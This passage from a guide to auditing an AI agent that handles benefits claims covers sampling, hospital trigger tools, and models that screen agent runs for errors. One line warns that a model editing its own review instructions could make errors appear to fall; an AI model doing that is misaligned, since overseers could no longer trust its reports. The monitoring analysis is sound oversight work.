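The office would have to review 960 random cases a month to find as many errors as the hospital in the example found events. At 20 minutes per case, that would take 320 hours, even with only one reviewer for each.

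A remedy that takes less reviewing time is to divide the month's cases into flagged and unflagged ones and draw at random from each group, which survey statisticians call stratified sampling. Under the Global Trigger Tool, hospitals should draw a random sample first and then search it for triggers, even if their triggers are electronic. That keeps the sample representative, but when errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on correct cases. The office can instead run its triggers on every case and correct arithmetically for sampling the two groups at different rates.

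| | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| Cases reviewed | 1,200 | 200 |
| Wrong cases found | 60 | 1 |
| Cases that each reviewed case represents | 3.3 | 230 |
| Estimated wrong cases | 200 | 230 |

The estimate for the month is 430 wrong cases, or 8.6 per 1,000. Dividing the 61 wrong cases found by the 1,400 reviewed would give about 44 per 1,000, which is about five times the estimate.

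More than half of this estimate comes from an error in a single unflagged case. If the reviewers had found no errors in the unflagged sample, the total would have been 200, and if they had found two, it would have been 660. The office should combine several months of unflagged samples before relying on the figure. If it can't have two reviewers check every case, it should assign the second reviewer to the unflagged cases, where missing one error lowers the estimate by 230.

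Reviewers must also not pick the flagged cases that look most likely to contain errors, because those would not represent the other 2,800. A program can select each flagged case with a probability of 30% when the trigger fires. For triggers that point to severe harm, such as a missing decision letter, the office can raise the probability to 100%. An error in a case selected at 100% counts once in the estimate, while an error in a case selected at 30% counts 3.3 times.

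### Language models as first reviewers

In the eight older hospital studies covered by *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, nurses screened 74,485 records, and physicians read only those that met certain trigger criteria. A language model could similarly screen agent runs, leaving people to review the ones it flags. Most tests of this idea have used runs that researchers already knew had failed.

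The AgentRx system finds the step at which a failed run could no longer be rescued. It writes checks from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the log, and applies them step by step. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, one check recounted the options in the shop's data. A language model, GPT-5 in the main tests, then reads the log and any violations the checks found, and picks the decisive step. The researchers compared its choices with human annotations of 170 runs. The last column shows the best of several versions.

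| Kind of task | Failed runs | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The incident logs had a median of only three steps, which made the right step easy to find. Customer service is more like the work of the benefits office, and the system was wrong more often than right on those runs. In a third of them, the main cause was missing information from the customer. The model never identified this cause in the results that the researchers broke down by cause. Violations can also lead the model to the wrong step. In one web task, the agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block that occurred much later.

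*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper system called LiteTrajEval. Fixed rules mark suspicious steps, a program shortens the log to 50,000 characters, and a language model reads the result once. The team ran LiteTrajEval on 73 of the AgentRx logs and compared it with a low-cost version of AgentRx that used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

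| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed web and file runs flagged | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Failed retail runs flagged | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Web and file failures located within three steps | 45.4% | 83.1% |
| Retail failures located within three steps | 59.2% | 82.1% |
| Cost for all 73 logs | $2.46 | $0.42 |

The location figures cover only the runs that each system flagged. In one retail run, the customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order. AgentRx pointed to an earlier step where the agent had written to the customer and used a tool in the same turn, the same trivial breach that filled AgentPex's reports. LiteTrajEval found the cancellation, but it listed three candidate steps while AgentRx listed one, and listing more steps gives a system more chances of a hit.

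At these prices, reading all 50,000 cases would cost the benefits office about $285 a month. The fixed rules cost even less but were not enough alone, because they flagged only 56.8% of the failed web and file runs and 31.0% of the retail ones. Several of the retail failures that LiteTrajEval missed involved wrong information from the customer or a missing confirmation. Together with AgentRx's results, this suggests that model reviewers are weak at noticing problems on the claimant's side of a case.

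Because all 73 runs had failed, the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Huawei also uses LiteTrajEval on an internal agent that investigates cloud incidents and runs hundreds of times a day. Phan and colleagues found the flagged steps plausible, but nobody had labelled which steps should be flagged, so there is no accuracy figure from real use.

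Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, checked for false alarms. They used GPT-5 to search 2,184 logs for answers to written questions, such as whether an airline agent's last action used the right tool with a wrong value. GPT-5 found an agent that had refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100, and another that had charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. It also found that the airline agent's file of examples contained real test questions, which was a fault in the test itself.

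People then read 116 of the flagged logs. They agreed with 87% of the flags for web research, 94% for the airline and 100% for reproducing scientific results. Kapoor and colleagues did not check the unflagged logs in this way because confirming that a long log contains no error is much harder. These percentages are therefore positive predictive values, and the share of errors that GPT-5 missed is unknown.

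Long logs are a problem for models too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested eight models on 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model saw the log up to the objection and had to name the decision that needed the user's attention, with evidence. Given the plain log, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of the sessions. When a program first grouped the log into requests, actions and responses, the range rose to 37 to 61%. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the plain logs and 42% on the longest third.

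A model may find the evidence without understanding it. In another experiment, the researchers altered programs so that they no longer matched their documentation but still passed their existing tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol organised evidence raised its score for locating the altered code from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. Newer models may do better, and benefits cases are usually simpler than software, but a reviewer should still read the passage a model cites and not rely on the model's description of it.

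Some systems make cases easier to review by presenting evidence alongside the verdict. *LEDGER* (2026) arranges an agent's records so that a reviewer can trace each reported result to its support. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists the checks it ran and the points it could not settle. *PRIME* (2026) specifies the evidence needed for each conclusion before the review begins, but it does not test whether the recorded observations are true. If a model misreads a date and records the wrong date as evidence, the later checks can all pass.

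### When the reviewer repeats the agent's mistake

If a checking model misses one in five wrong cases, whatever the cause, it will miss 100 of the office's 500. But suppose 200 of the 500 involve handwritten dates, and the checker misreads 80% of the dates that the agent misread. It will then miss 160 of those cases and 60 of the other 300, or 220 in total, though its reports would look the same as before.

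Agreement between two models is only weak evidence that their answers are correct, because both can make the same mistake. Kapoor and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 answer one of the questions GPT-5 answered, and the two models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82.

Two models may make the same error because both received the same blurred image or last year's benefit rates. People can make the same error too if they read the agent's summary before the form, or if the office's own guidance is wrong.

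The reviewer should therefore start from different material. A person or a model from another company can copy the key dates and amounts from the original scan before seeing the agent's entries. Reviewers could also phone the claimants in a tenth of the unflagged cases drawn each month, or 20 cases, and ask about the rent and who lives in the home, in case the form itself is wrong.

### What people should decide

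Models can copy out fields, line up documents, look for mismatches and suggest codes. People should review the entire sample of unflagged cases, because the office uses it to check both the triggers and the models. People should also settle questions that call for judgment, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for reporting a change late, and every case that could cause severe harm.

A model could dismiss flags from triggers for minor errors, which would save a lot of time. The dismissed cases should join the unflagged group before the draw, so that each still has a small chance of human review.

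Decisions that affect a claimant, such as changing a payment or asking for money back, need a named person whom the claimant can challenge. So do changes to the model's review instructions. Fox and colleagues found that rewording alone could raise the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%, so a model that changed its own instructions could make the error rate appear to fall.

### One flagged case, from draw to code

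A claimant sends the benefits office a handwritten form about new childcare costs. The form lists a daughter born on 14 May 2019. The agent enters the costs correctly but also changes the daughter's date of birth in the record to 14 May 2018. The family's £15 weekly supplement, which should end on the girl's sixteenth birthday in 2035, will now end in 2034.

The program's trigger flags the case for review because the supplement has a new end date that no form explains. A language model reviews the case first. It quotes the old and new dates, finds "2018" in the agent's copy of the form, and suggests that the claimant was correcting an old mistake, which would make the flag a false alarm. But the model cannot dismiss the flag, because losing a year of the supplement is not a minor error.

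Two reviewers separately open the original scan without seeing the model's suggestion. At full size, the last digit is clearly a 9. The birth certificate on file also gives 2019, and the claimant has not ticked the box for correcting personal details. Both reviewers conclude that the new date is wrong.

One reviewer codes the process as "changing the record", and the other codes it as "calculating" because the end date is also wrong. The office codes only the earliest departure in a chain, so they agree on "changing the record". The case notes mention only the childcare costs, which the agent did update, so there is no false report.

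They then open the log and see that the software had shrunk the scan before passing it to the agent. In the smaller image, the 9 looks like an 8. The agent copied the date as 2018, saw 2019 in the record a few steps later, and changed it to 2018. Under the office's procedure, it should have asked staff before changing a date that a certificate supports. It would not have changed the date without the misreading, so this is one error, and the capability that failed is reading.

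One reviewer blames only the agent, and the other blames the software too. The appeals officer decides on "both", because the image was poor and the agent had the correct date available. The officer adds a codebook rule for images that are less legible than their originals.

| Field | Final code | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Changing the record | Change history |
| Problem | Wrong content | Original scan and birth certificate |
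| False report | No | Case notes |
| Responsibility | Both | Shrunken image and the correct date, both in the log |
| Stage | Carrying out | Agent log |
| Capability | Reading | The agent's first copy of the date |

The error has caused no harm so far, and the possible harm is moderate because a year of the supplement is worth £780. The reviewers check the payment and the letter for a second error and find none. A clerk restores the date of birth. The program selected the case with a probability of 30%, so the case counts as 3.3 wrong cases in the month's estimate.

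## Measuring how many errors the triggers miss

A trigger caught the misread date of birth. But most of the benefits office's cases set off no trigger, and errors in those cases go unnoticed unless someone reads cases that look fine. If the triggers find 60 errors a month, the office can't tell from that number alone whether they are catching most of the agent's errors or only a small share.

### Four measures of accuracy

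The invented office estimated from its sample that 430 of the month's 50,000 cases were wrong, 200 of them flagged. The cases fall into four groups, depending on whether they were wrong or correct and whether they were flagged.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Unflagged | 230 | 45,770 | 46,000 |
| Total | 430 | 49,570 | 50,000 |

The standard measures of accuracy follow from the table:

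- sensitivity = wrong cases flagged ÷ all wrong cases = 200 ÷ 430 ≈ 47%
- specificity = correct cases left unflagged ÷ all correct cases = 45,770 ÷ 49,570 ≈ 92%
- positive predictive value = wrong cases flagged ÷ all flagged cases = 200 ÷ 4,000 = 5%
- negative predictive value = correct cases left unflagged ÷ all unflagged cases = 45,770 ÷ 46,000 ≈ 99.5%

Reviewers who read only flagged cases can fill in only the top row, which gives them the positive predictive value. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, they must also read some unflagged cases. A high negative predictive value means little when errors are rare, because an office that flagged nothing would still score 99.1%.

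### What hospitals have measured

Many hospitals have used trigger tools without checking their accuracy. The 2025 review *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* covers 100 studies from 37 countries, and 66 of them do not report predictive values. The review averaged figures from ten of the 75 studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, which gave a sensitivity of 86.6%, a specificity of 68.2%, a positive predictive value of 54.5% and a negative predictive value of 80.9%.

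These are plain averages, so a small study counts as much as a large one. They also can't all describe the same patients. With that sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 54.5% would require about 31% of patients to have suffered an adverse event, while a negative predictive value of 80.9% would require about 55%. The figures probably come from different sets of studies.

The tool performed much worse in a North Carolina study, *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek and colleagues, 2011). Two sets of reviewers, one working at the hospitals and the other hired by a contract research company, applied the tool to the same records, ten per quarter from each of ten hospitals over six years. Experienced users of the tool then reviewed a tenth of the records, and their findings served as the correct answers. The hospitals'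 reviewers had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 94%, and the company's reviewers had 34% and 93%.

The 2025 review and Sharek and colleagues measured different stages of the process. The 2025 review treats the triggers as a screen, defining the positive predictive value as the chance that a patient whose record contains a trigger has suffered an adverse event. Sharek and colleagues scored the teams' final verdicts, after the reviewers had followed up the triggers and dismissed the false alarms. That step should raise specificity, but it also gives reviewers a second chance to miss something. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that North Carolina's reviewers were half as good as the others.

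Studies also differ in whether they calculate positive predictive value per record or per trigger. In *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, the same tool had a positive predictive value of 48.9% per record with at least one trigger, but 22.8% per trigger. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology* counts single triggers and reports 30.4% for the Global Trigger Tool and 40.3% for the Harvard Medical Practice Study method, an older set of 18 screening criteria. The 2025 review includes that 40.3% in its average for the Harvard method without separating per-record and per-trigger values.

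Nobody knows how many adverse events really happened. The Health Quality & Safety Commission's *The global trigger tool* (2016), a review of 148 studies for New Zealand's hospitals, uses a full reading of the record as its working standard but acknowledges that the tool's true accuracy remains unknown. Even against that standard, results vary widely. At the largest of the three hospitals in the 2011 American comparison, the tool had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 100%. A related tool, tested on 50 records of ear, nose and throat patients at a Boston hospital, had a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 82%.

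*Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reporting such studies, explains that definitions affect the score too. The Harvard method includes omissions, which the Global Trigger Tool excludes, but it counts only harm that led to disability, death or a longer stay. If reviewers overlook a ward's failure to give antibiotics to a patient with sepsis, that can count as a miss under the Harvard method but not under the Global Trigger Tool.

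A benefits office can check for some errors more reliably than by reading the whole file, for example by asking a landlord to confirm the rent. It should still record what its reviewers compared each case with, because a sensitivity of 80% measured against the file doesn't account for errors that the file can't reveal.

### Does the accuracy of single triggers matter?

In *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, Roger Resar, who helped develop the tool, treats the accuracy of its triggers as less important than the sampling and the fixed method of review. For Resar, a good trigger is one that reviewers can find and judge quickly. Reviewers also find harm in other ways, such as by reading the discharge codes or by chance while turning pages. About 20% of the harm they find has no trigger attached.

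This argument is sound when a tool is used to track a rate. If reviewers read a random sample and miss the same share of events every month, the count will be too low but the trend will be right. The argument is much weaker for an office that uses triggers to choose which cases people open, because an error that sets off no trigger will probably go unseen.

The argument also depends on reviewers being consistent. Resar usually disregards a hospital's first four to six results, because the team is still learning. A benefits office with new reviewers could do the same. Otherwise, as the reviewers get better at finding errors, the office may think the agent's work is getting worse.

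### How far reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure this consistency with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a 2026 study, a nurse independently reviewed 35 records and agreed with the study's reviewers on 30 of them (85.7%). The reported kappa is 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the records. The reviewers resolved all five disagreements by rechecking the records together.

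Results like this are common. In North Carolina, kappa was between 0.40 and 0.60 for the presence, number and severity of adverse events. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital's review committee reassessed 50 records. Kappa was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred but 0.32 for whether it was preventable. Agreement was much worse in Sweden, where five teams with at least three years' experience each did only slightly better than chance, according to AHRQ PSNet's *triggers and trigger tools*.

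According to the New Zealand review, the usual level of agreement between reviewers may be too low to detect real changes over time. Griffin and Resar nevertheless advise single hospitals against exhaustive studies of agreement and prefer monthly meetings where the team compares its verdicts. Such meetings are also a sensible use of time for an office with two or three reviewers.

Kappa is hard to interpret when findings are rare. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019), a team of nurses screened 100 records twice, without seeing their first results the second time. For one trigger, an adverse drug reaction, the two rounds agreed on 92 records, yet kappa was −0.03. The nurses had marked two records in the first round and six different ones in the second, so the 92 agreements were all on records in which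 neither round had found the trigger.

Suppose two reviewers in the benefits office read the same 1,000 random cases. Each marks ten as wrong, and six of those cases are the same. Their verdicts match in 992 cases, or 99.2%, but kappa is only 0.60, because two people who each picked ten cases at random would match in about 98%. The office should also report that both reviewers marked six of the 14 cases that at least one of them marked, since this is easier to understand than either statistic.

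The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. If the second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's ten errors, that reviewer's sensitivity is about 60%. The ten errors the second reviewer found would then be 60% of the total, or

10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 errors

of which 14 are known and about three are not. The method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently and that all 14 are real. If they share a blind spot, the estimate will be too low.

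Reviewers agree more often on triggers that need no judgment. In the New Zealand review, kappa between nurses was 0.02 to 0.22 for triggers such as oversedation, and 0.76 to 1.0 for triggers such as a laboratory result above a fixed limit. A program that searches change histories always returns the same results for the same search, so the benefits office needs to measure agreement only on the verdicts that follow.

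### What happens when errors are rare

The Global Trigger Tool's average results look respectable partly because adverse events are common in hospitals. If 30% of the benefits office's cases were wrong, a trigger list with the tool's average sensitivity and specificity would flag 12,990 wrong cases and 11,130 correct ones, so 54% of the flags would be right.

At a 1% error rate, there are 500 wrong cases and 49,500 correct ones, and the same list would flag

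0.866 × 500 = 433 wrong cases

(1 − 0.682) × 49,500 ≈ 15,740 correct cases

That makes about 16,170 flags, of which 2.7% point to real errors. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 5,400 hours a month, or the work of about 36 full-time staff. The list is no worse than before, but there are far more correct cases for it to flag by mistake.

Reviewers would still find errors faster among the flagged cases than in a random sample, about one every 12 hours compared with one every 33. But an office with 100 hours a month to review flagged cases could read only 300 of the 16,170, and would find about eight errors.

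One remedy is a narrower trigger, which flags fewer cases and misses more errors. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) compares two detection methods on real patient records, for an event even rarer than the office's errors. Nurses read the records of 10,066 patients in Calgary and found 40 who had developed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as a result of their care. The researchers then tried to find those 40 with a simple rule based on the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign to each stay, and with a language model that read extracts from the notes and answered yes or no.

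The table applies their results to the benefits office, alongside the Global Trigger Tool's averages. The language model is Gemma, in the setting that best balanced false alarms and misses.

| | Global Trigger Tool averages | Language model | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.6% | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| Specificity | 68.2% | 98.4% | 99.85% |
| Wrong cases flagged | 433 | 438 | 73 |
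| Correct cases flagged | 15,741 | 792 | 74 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.7% | 36% | 49% |
| Wrong cases missed | 67 | 62 | 427 |
| Hours at 20 minutes a flag | 5,391 | 410 | 49 |

The narrow rule would be well worth the reading time, since it would find an error for every 40 minutes of reading, but it would miss 427 of the 500 wrong cases. An office has time for several rules like this, each aimed at a different error, as long as it doesn't mistake their high predictive values for good coverage.

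Specificity has the greatest effect on the workload. Each percentage point lost adds 495 false alarms a month, or 165 hours of work. At a 1% error rate, a screen that catches 90% of errors needs a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its flags to be right.

The language model's column is probably too optimistic for clerical work, because the model had to look for only one condition. A benefits agent can go wrong in dozens of ways. If the office asked 20 separate questions about each case, and each question wrongly flagged a different 1.6% of correct cases at random, the combined specificity would be

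0.984^20 ≈ 72%

which is close to the Global Trigger Tool's average. A tool with 53 triggers has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Language models as screens for clinical records

Cheligeer and colleagues tested four models in four settings each. In 14 of the 16 combinations, sensitivity was between 87.5% and 100%, but at most 17% of the flags were correct. In its best setting, Mistral 7B found all 40 patients but raised about six false alarms for each one.

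Most of the false alarms came from misreading the context. The models mistook a past blood clot for a current one, a suspected diagnosis for a confirmed one, or a drug given to prevent clots for evidence of a clot. A model checking benefits cases could similarly mistake a claimant's old rent, quoted in the notes, for the current rent. All four models were small and are now old, so newer ones should make fewer of these mistakes.

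Other hospital studies show the same combination of high sensitivity and low predictive value. Zitu, Manne and colleagues review 19 studies of cancer patients in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025). In one, the model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only 15% of its flags were right. These figures imply that about 1% of the hospital visits involved the event, the same as the benefits office's error rate. Zitu and colleagues recommend using such models to select cases for a pharmacist to judge.

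Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for infections after surgery. Infection-control staff would otherwise have had to screen every patient. The model caught every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, even though it wrongly flagged about 31% of the other cases. The benefits office doesn't have to read all 50,000 of its cases, so the flags would add to its reviewers' work.

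Changing the model can also change the number of flags. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (2026) tested commercial models on 288 emergency visits that electronic triggers had flagged. The models were about equally good at separating missed diagnoses from the rest, but their thresholds for answering yes differed. If the benefits office replaces its checking model and the flags double, it should measure the new model's accuracy before concluding that the agent is making more errors.

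### Estimating the misses from unflagged cases

To learn what a screen misses, someone has to read cases it passed. In the 2019 study of deceased patients, Klein and colleagues had the hospital's review committee examine 50 records nurses had flagged and 50 they had not. The researchers scaled the results up to all 2,182 deaths and estimated that the screen had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 58%.

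The committee found seven adverse events in the 50 records that had originally gone unflagged. Five were in records where the nurses noticed a trigger on the second screening, and the other two were in records without a trigger in either round. The researchers give a range of 90.1% to 94.2% for the sensitivity, which is far too narrow for an estimate that depends on so few missed events. That width would be about right if the committee had read all 2,182 records, so the calculation appears to treat the scaled-up numbers as real observations.

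Finding no errors at all is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the benefits office uses the broad trigger list, which leaves about 33,800 cases unflagged, and reviewers find no errors in a random 300 of them. To see how high the error rate could still be, the office can look for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

One per cent of 33,800 cases is about 340 errors. If the list had missed that many, its sensitivity would be 433 ÷ (433 + 340) ≈ 56%, not 87%. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To lower the upper limit from 340 errors to 100, they would have to read about 1,000 unflagged cases and find no errors, which would take about 340 hours.

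When reviewers do find errors, the estimate for the whole month is

total = N₁ × (x₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ ÷ n₂)

where *N* is the number of cases in a group, *n* the number reviewed and *x* the number found wrong. Group 1 is the flagged cases, and group 2 the unflagged. This is how the sample of 1,200 flagged and 200 unflagged cases led to the estimate of 430.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. For each group, with *p* = *x* ÷ *n*, its square is

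N² × (1 − n ÷ N) × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

The standard error is about 21 for the flagged cases and 229 for the unflagged ones. To combine them, the office adds their squares and takes the square root, which gives about 230. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 unflagged cases.

The usual range of two standard errors either side of the estimate would run from below zero to about 890, even though reviewers have already found 61 wrong cases. With so few errors, it is better to use an exact binomial calculation, which most statistics software can do. For one error in 200, the 95% range is roughly 0.013% to 2.75%, or between 6 and about 1,270 errors among the 46,000 unflagged cases. The triggers' sensitivity, calculated earlier as 47%, could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 97%, ignoring the small uncertainty about the flagged cases.

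If reviewers combine six months of samples and find six errors in 1,200 unflagged cases, the estimated range narrows to about 85 to 500 missed errors a month, and the sensitivity range narrows to between 29% and 70%. Combining samples works only if the agent and the trigger list stay much the same for those six months.

The office could also move reviewers' time from flagged cases to unflagged ones. In 50 hours, reviewers can check either 600 flagged cases at five minutes each or 150 unflagged ones at 20 minutes each. Moving those hours would reduce the standard error from 230 to about 177, but some 30 errors would go unfound that month. This is probably worthwhile for a new agent, when the office knows least about what its triggers miss. Later, it may be better to use the time to find those 30 errors for the claimants they affect.

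### When the reviewers are wrong

The estimator assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the cases they read. If they don't, the office should divide each group's estimate by the share they recognise. That share is probably lower for unflagged cases, where no trigger points to the right page. If reviewers recognise 95% of the errors in flagged cases and 60% in unflagged ones, the estimate becomes

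200 ÷ 0.95 + 230 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 594

The office can measure these shares without affecting real claimants by adding copies of old cases with planted errors to the reviewers' pile.

Correct cases marked as wrong distort the estimate even more. Suppose reviewers as accurate as North Carolina's hospital teams read 1,000 random benefits cases, ten of which are wrong. They would catch about five of the ten, but at a specificity of 94% they would also mark 59 correct cases as wrong. The office would report an error rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 1%. A second person should therefore check the error against the form or the rule, or with the claimant, before an unflagged case is counted as wrong. This takes little time when there are only one or two such cases a month, each representing 230 others.

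### Errors that come in clusters

One agent handles all of the office's cases with the same model, instructions and software. If one of 40 clerks misunderstands the backdating rule, about a fortieth of the cases are at risk, and a colleague may notice the difference. An agent that misapplies the rule can get every similar case wrong in the same way. A new version of the model or a redesigned form can also suddenly introduce a fault.

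Clustered errors make the monthly count vary much more. If 500 errors a month occurred independently, the count would typically vary by about √500 ≈ 22. If they instead came from an average of five independent faults, each causing 100 errors, it would vary by about 100 × √5 ≈ 224. A rise from 500 to 700 would be strong evidence of a change in the first case, but could easily be chance in the second. In that second case, the month's 500 errors help the office predict next month's count only about as well as five independent errors would.

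A random draw from one month's list copes well with clusters, because it picks cases one at a time. Reviewers lose that protection if they take batches for convenience, such as ten neighbouring cases from each of 30 places in the queue. Neighbouring cases may share a form or a software fault, so the tenth adds little to the first nine. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

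Here *m* is the number of cases in a batch, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical results. With batches of ten and an invented ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 cases give about as much information as 300 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 81 independent ones. If none of the 300 is wrong, the error rate among the unflagged cases could still be about 3.7%, or some 1,250 errors instead of 340.

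The size of a cluster also affects whether a random sample will reveal the fault behind it. A fault that affects 230 of the 46,000 unflagged cases has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 200 random ones, while a fault that affects 20 has about an 8% chance. Even if the smaller fault continues for a year and reviewers read 2,400 unflagged cases in that time, they have a 35% chance of never seeing it. The office needs a trigger for a fault this small if it stops a child's supplement or loses an appeal.

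When errors cluster, finding one can lead to many more. The single wrong case among the 200 might be a one-off, or the agent might have recorded a monthly rent as weekly. A program can search the other 45,800 unflagged cases for that kind of mistake. If it finds 180 in all, including the first, the office has an actual count of that error and can remove those cases from the estimate.

The remaining 45,820 unflagged cases may still contain other errors. The reviewers read 199 of them and found none, but by the rule-of-three shortcut, that result still allows up to about 690. The office also needs a new random sample the following month, because it used the old one to choose which fault to search for.

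Griffey and colleagues recommend that studies state whether events with the same root cause count once or separately. The benefits office should record both the number of wrong cases and the number of faults that caused them. The wrong payments to the 180 claimants count as 180 wrong cases, but they all come from one fault and need one repair to the agent.

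## Correcting errors and checking that the fix worked

A clerk can restore one child's date of birth in a few minutes, but the software that shrank the scan is still running and has probably blurred dates on other forms. The office should first stop the error from recurring. It should then search past cases for the same error (a *look-back*), correct the records and everything copied from them, and compensate the people affected. Finally, it should permanently change the agent, the procedure or the form.

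### Stopping the repetition

A look-back can take years, and each month that the error goes unfixed adds more cases. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, therefore fixed its calculations first when it found a tiny automated error in 2026. To work out a pensioner's taxable State Pension, HMRC should count one week at the previous year's rate and 51 weeks at the new rate. Ross Martin's *HMRC apologises for State Pension tax calculation error* explains that HMRC's systems had counted 52 weeks at the new rate since 2010. A basic-rate taxpayer on the full new State Pension overpaid an average of £2.30 a year, which is 20% tax on a weekly rise of £11.50.

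Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, told Parliament that the authority corrected the calculation on 25 August for most of those affected. Repayments for past years will follow.

A temporary stop can be limited to the part of the work where the errors occur. If staff at the benefits office took over all 4,000 handwritten forms each month, they would need about 667 hours at ten minutes a form. If the agent kept processing the forms and a clerk confirmed only the dates, at one minute a form, the checks would take about 67 hours. The office should also suspend any routine deletion of logs and scans, because staff will need them for the look-back.

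### How the State Pension errors built up

Human staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made small clerical errors in the State Pension that went uncorrected for decades. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) describes how the errors happened.

Under the rules for people who claimed before April 2016, a pension could rise years after the first claim, when the claimant's husband or wife reached pension age, when their partner died, or when the claimant turned 80. Caseworkers had to set a reminder by hand to review the claim. Sometimes they didn't, and DWP also prioritised new claims over acting on the reminders that were set. Staff who acted on reminders made further mistakes, because they had to combine information from at least three computer systems under rules that only a few specialists fully understood.

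When a reminder is missing, there is no visible sign of the error, and the pension stays at an amount that used to be right. The oldest underpayment DWP had found by 2021 dated back to 1985.

DWP's quality checks missed the problem because, from 2009, they covered recent events such as a change of address and not the whole payment. A checker could correctly approve a widow's new address even if her pension had been too low for ten years. DWP also measured errors by sampling, but the money lost in any one year was too small to stand out. The number of people underpaid was easier to detect, because about 0.9% of those on the older pension were receiving too little. Full reviews of 1,000 randomly chosen claims would have found about nine of them. DWP would then have had to check whether the nine underpayments had a common cause, which it did not routinely do.

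People outside DWP exposed the errors. The former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies began sending DWP examples in January 2020 and published an estimate of the underpayments in May. DWP confirmed a significant problem in August, after scanning its whole system.

### How DWP ran the look-back

The look-back began in January 2021. Baroness Sherlock, a DWP minister, wrote in a letter that computer scans picked out claims at risk and that DWP processed them with a purpose-built case management tool, some automation and experienced staff. The final figures, to 31 March 2025, come from DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025). A claim can appear in more than one group.

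| Group | Claims checked | Underpayments found | Share of checks | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 | 15% | £252.8m |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 | 11% | £483.4m |
| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 | 37% | £68.5m |
| Total | 877,508 | 130,948 | 15% | £804.7m |

In 2021 DWP expected to find 134,000 underpaid pensioners and to owe them £1,053 million. Its estimate of the number of pensioners was nearly right, but the final sum was about a quarter lower. It also expected to review about 400,000 cases, but eventually made more than twice that many checks.

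Correcting the errors was hard for some of the same reasons they had occurred. The National Audit Office found that staff correcting old mistakes in the first half of 2021 made new ones, because the process was still manual and they still did not understand the rules. Some pensioners who had asked about their payments may have been wrongly told that they were correct. DWP also normally deleted records four years after a pensioner's death, which made it difficult to pay the families.

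Even a completed look-back corrects only the fault it was set up to find. LCP, a pensions consultancy, reports that DWP was underpaying six in every 100 State Pension claims in 2024-25, up from five the year before. One of the main causes was a separate fault in the records of parents. Davies (2026), in *Report on Accounts*, puts State Pension underpayments in 2025-26 at £390 million, or 0.3% of spending on the pension.

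### Searching an agent's past cases

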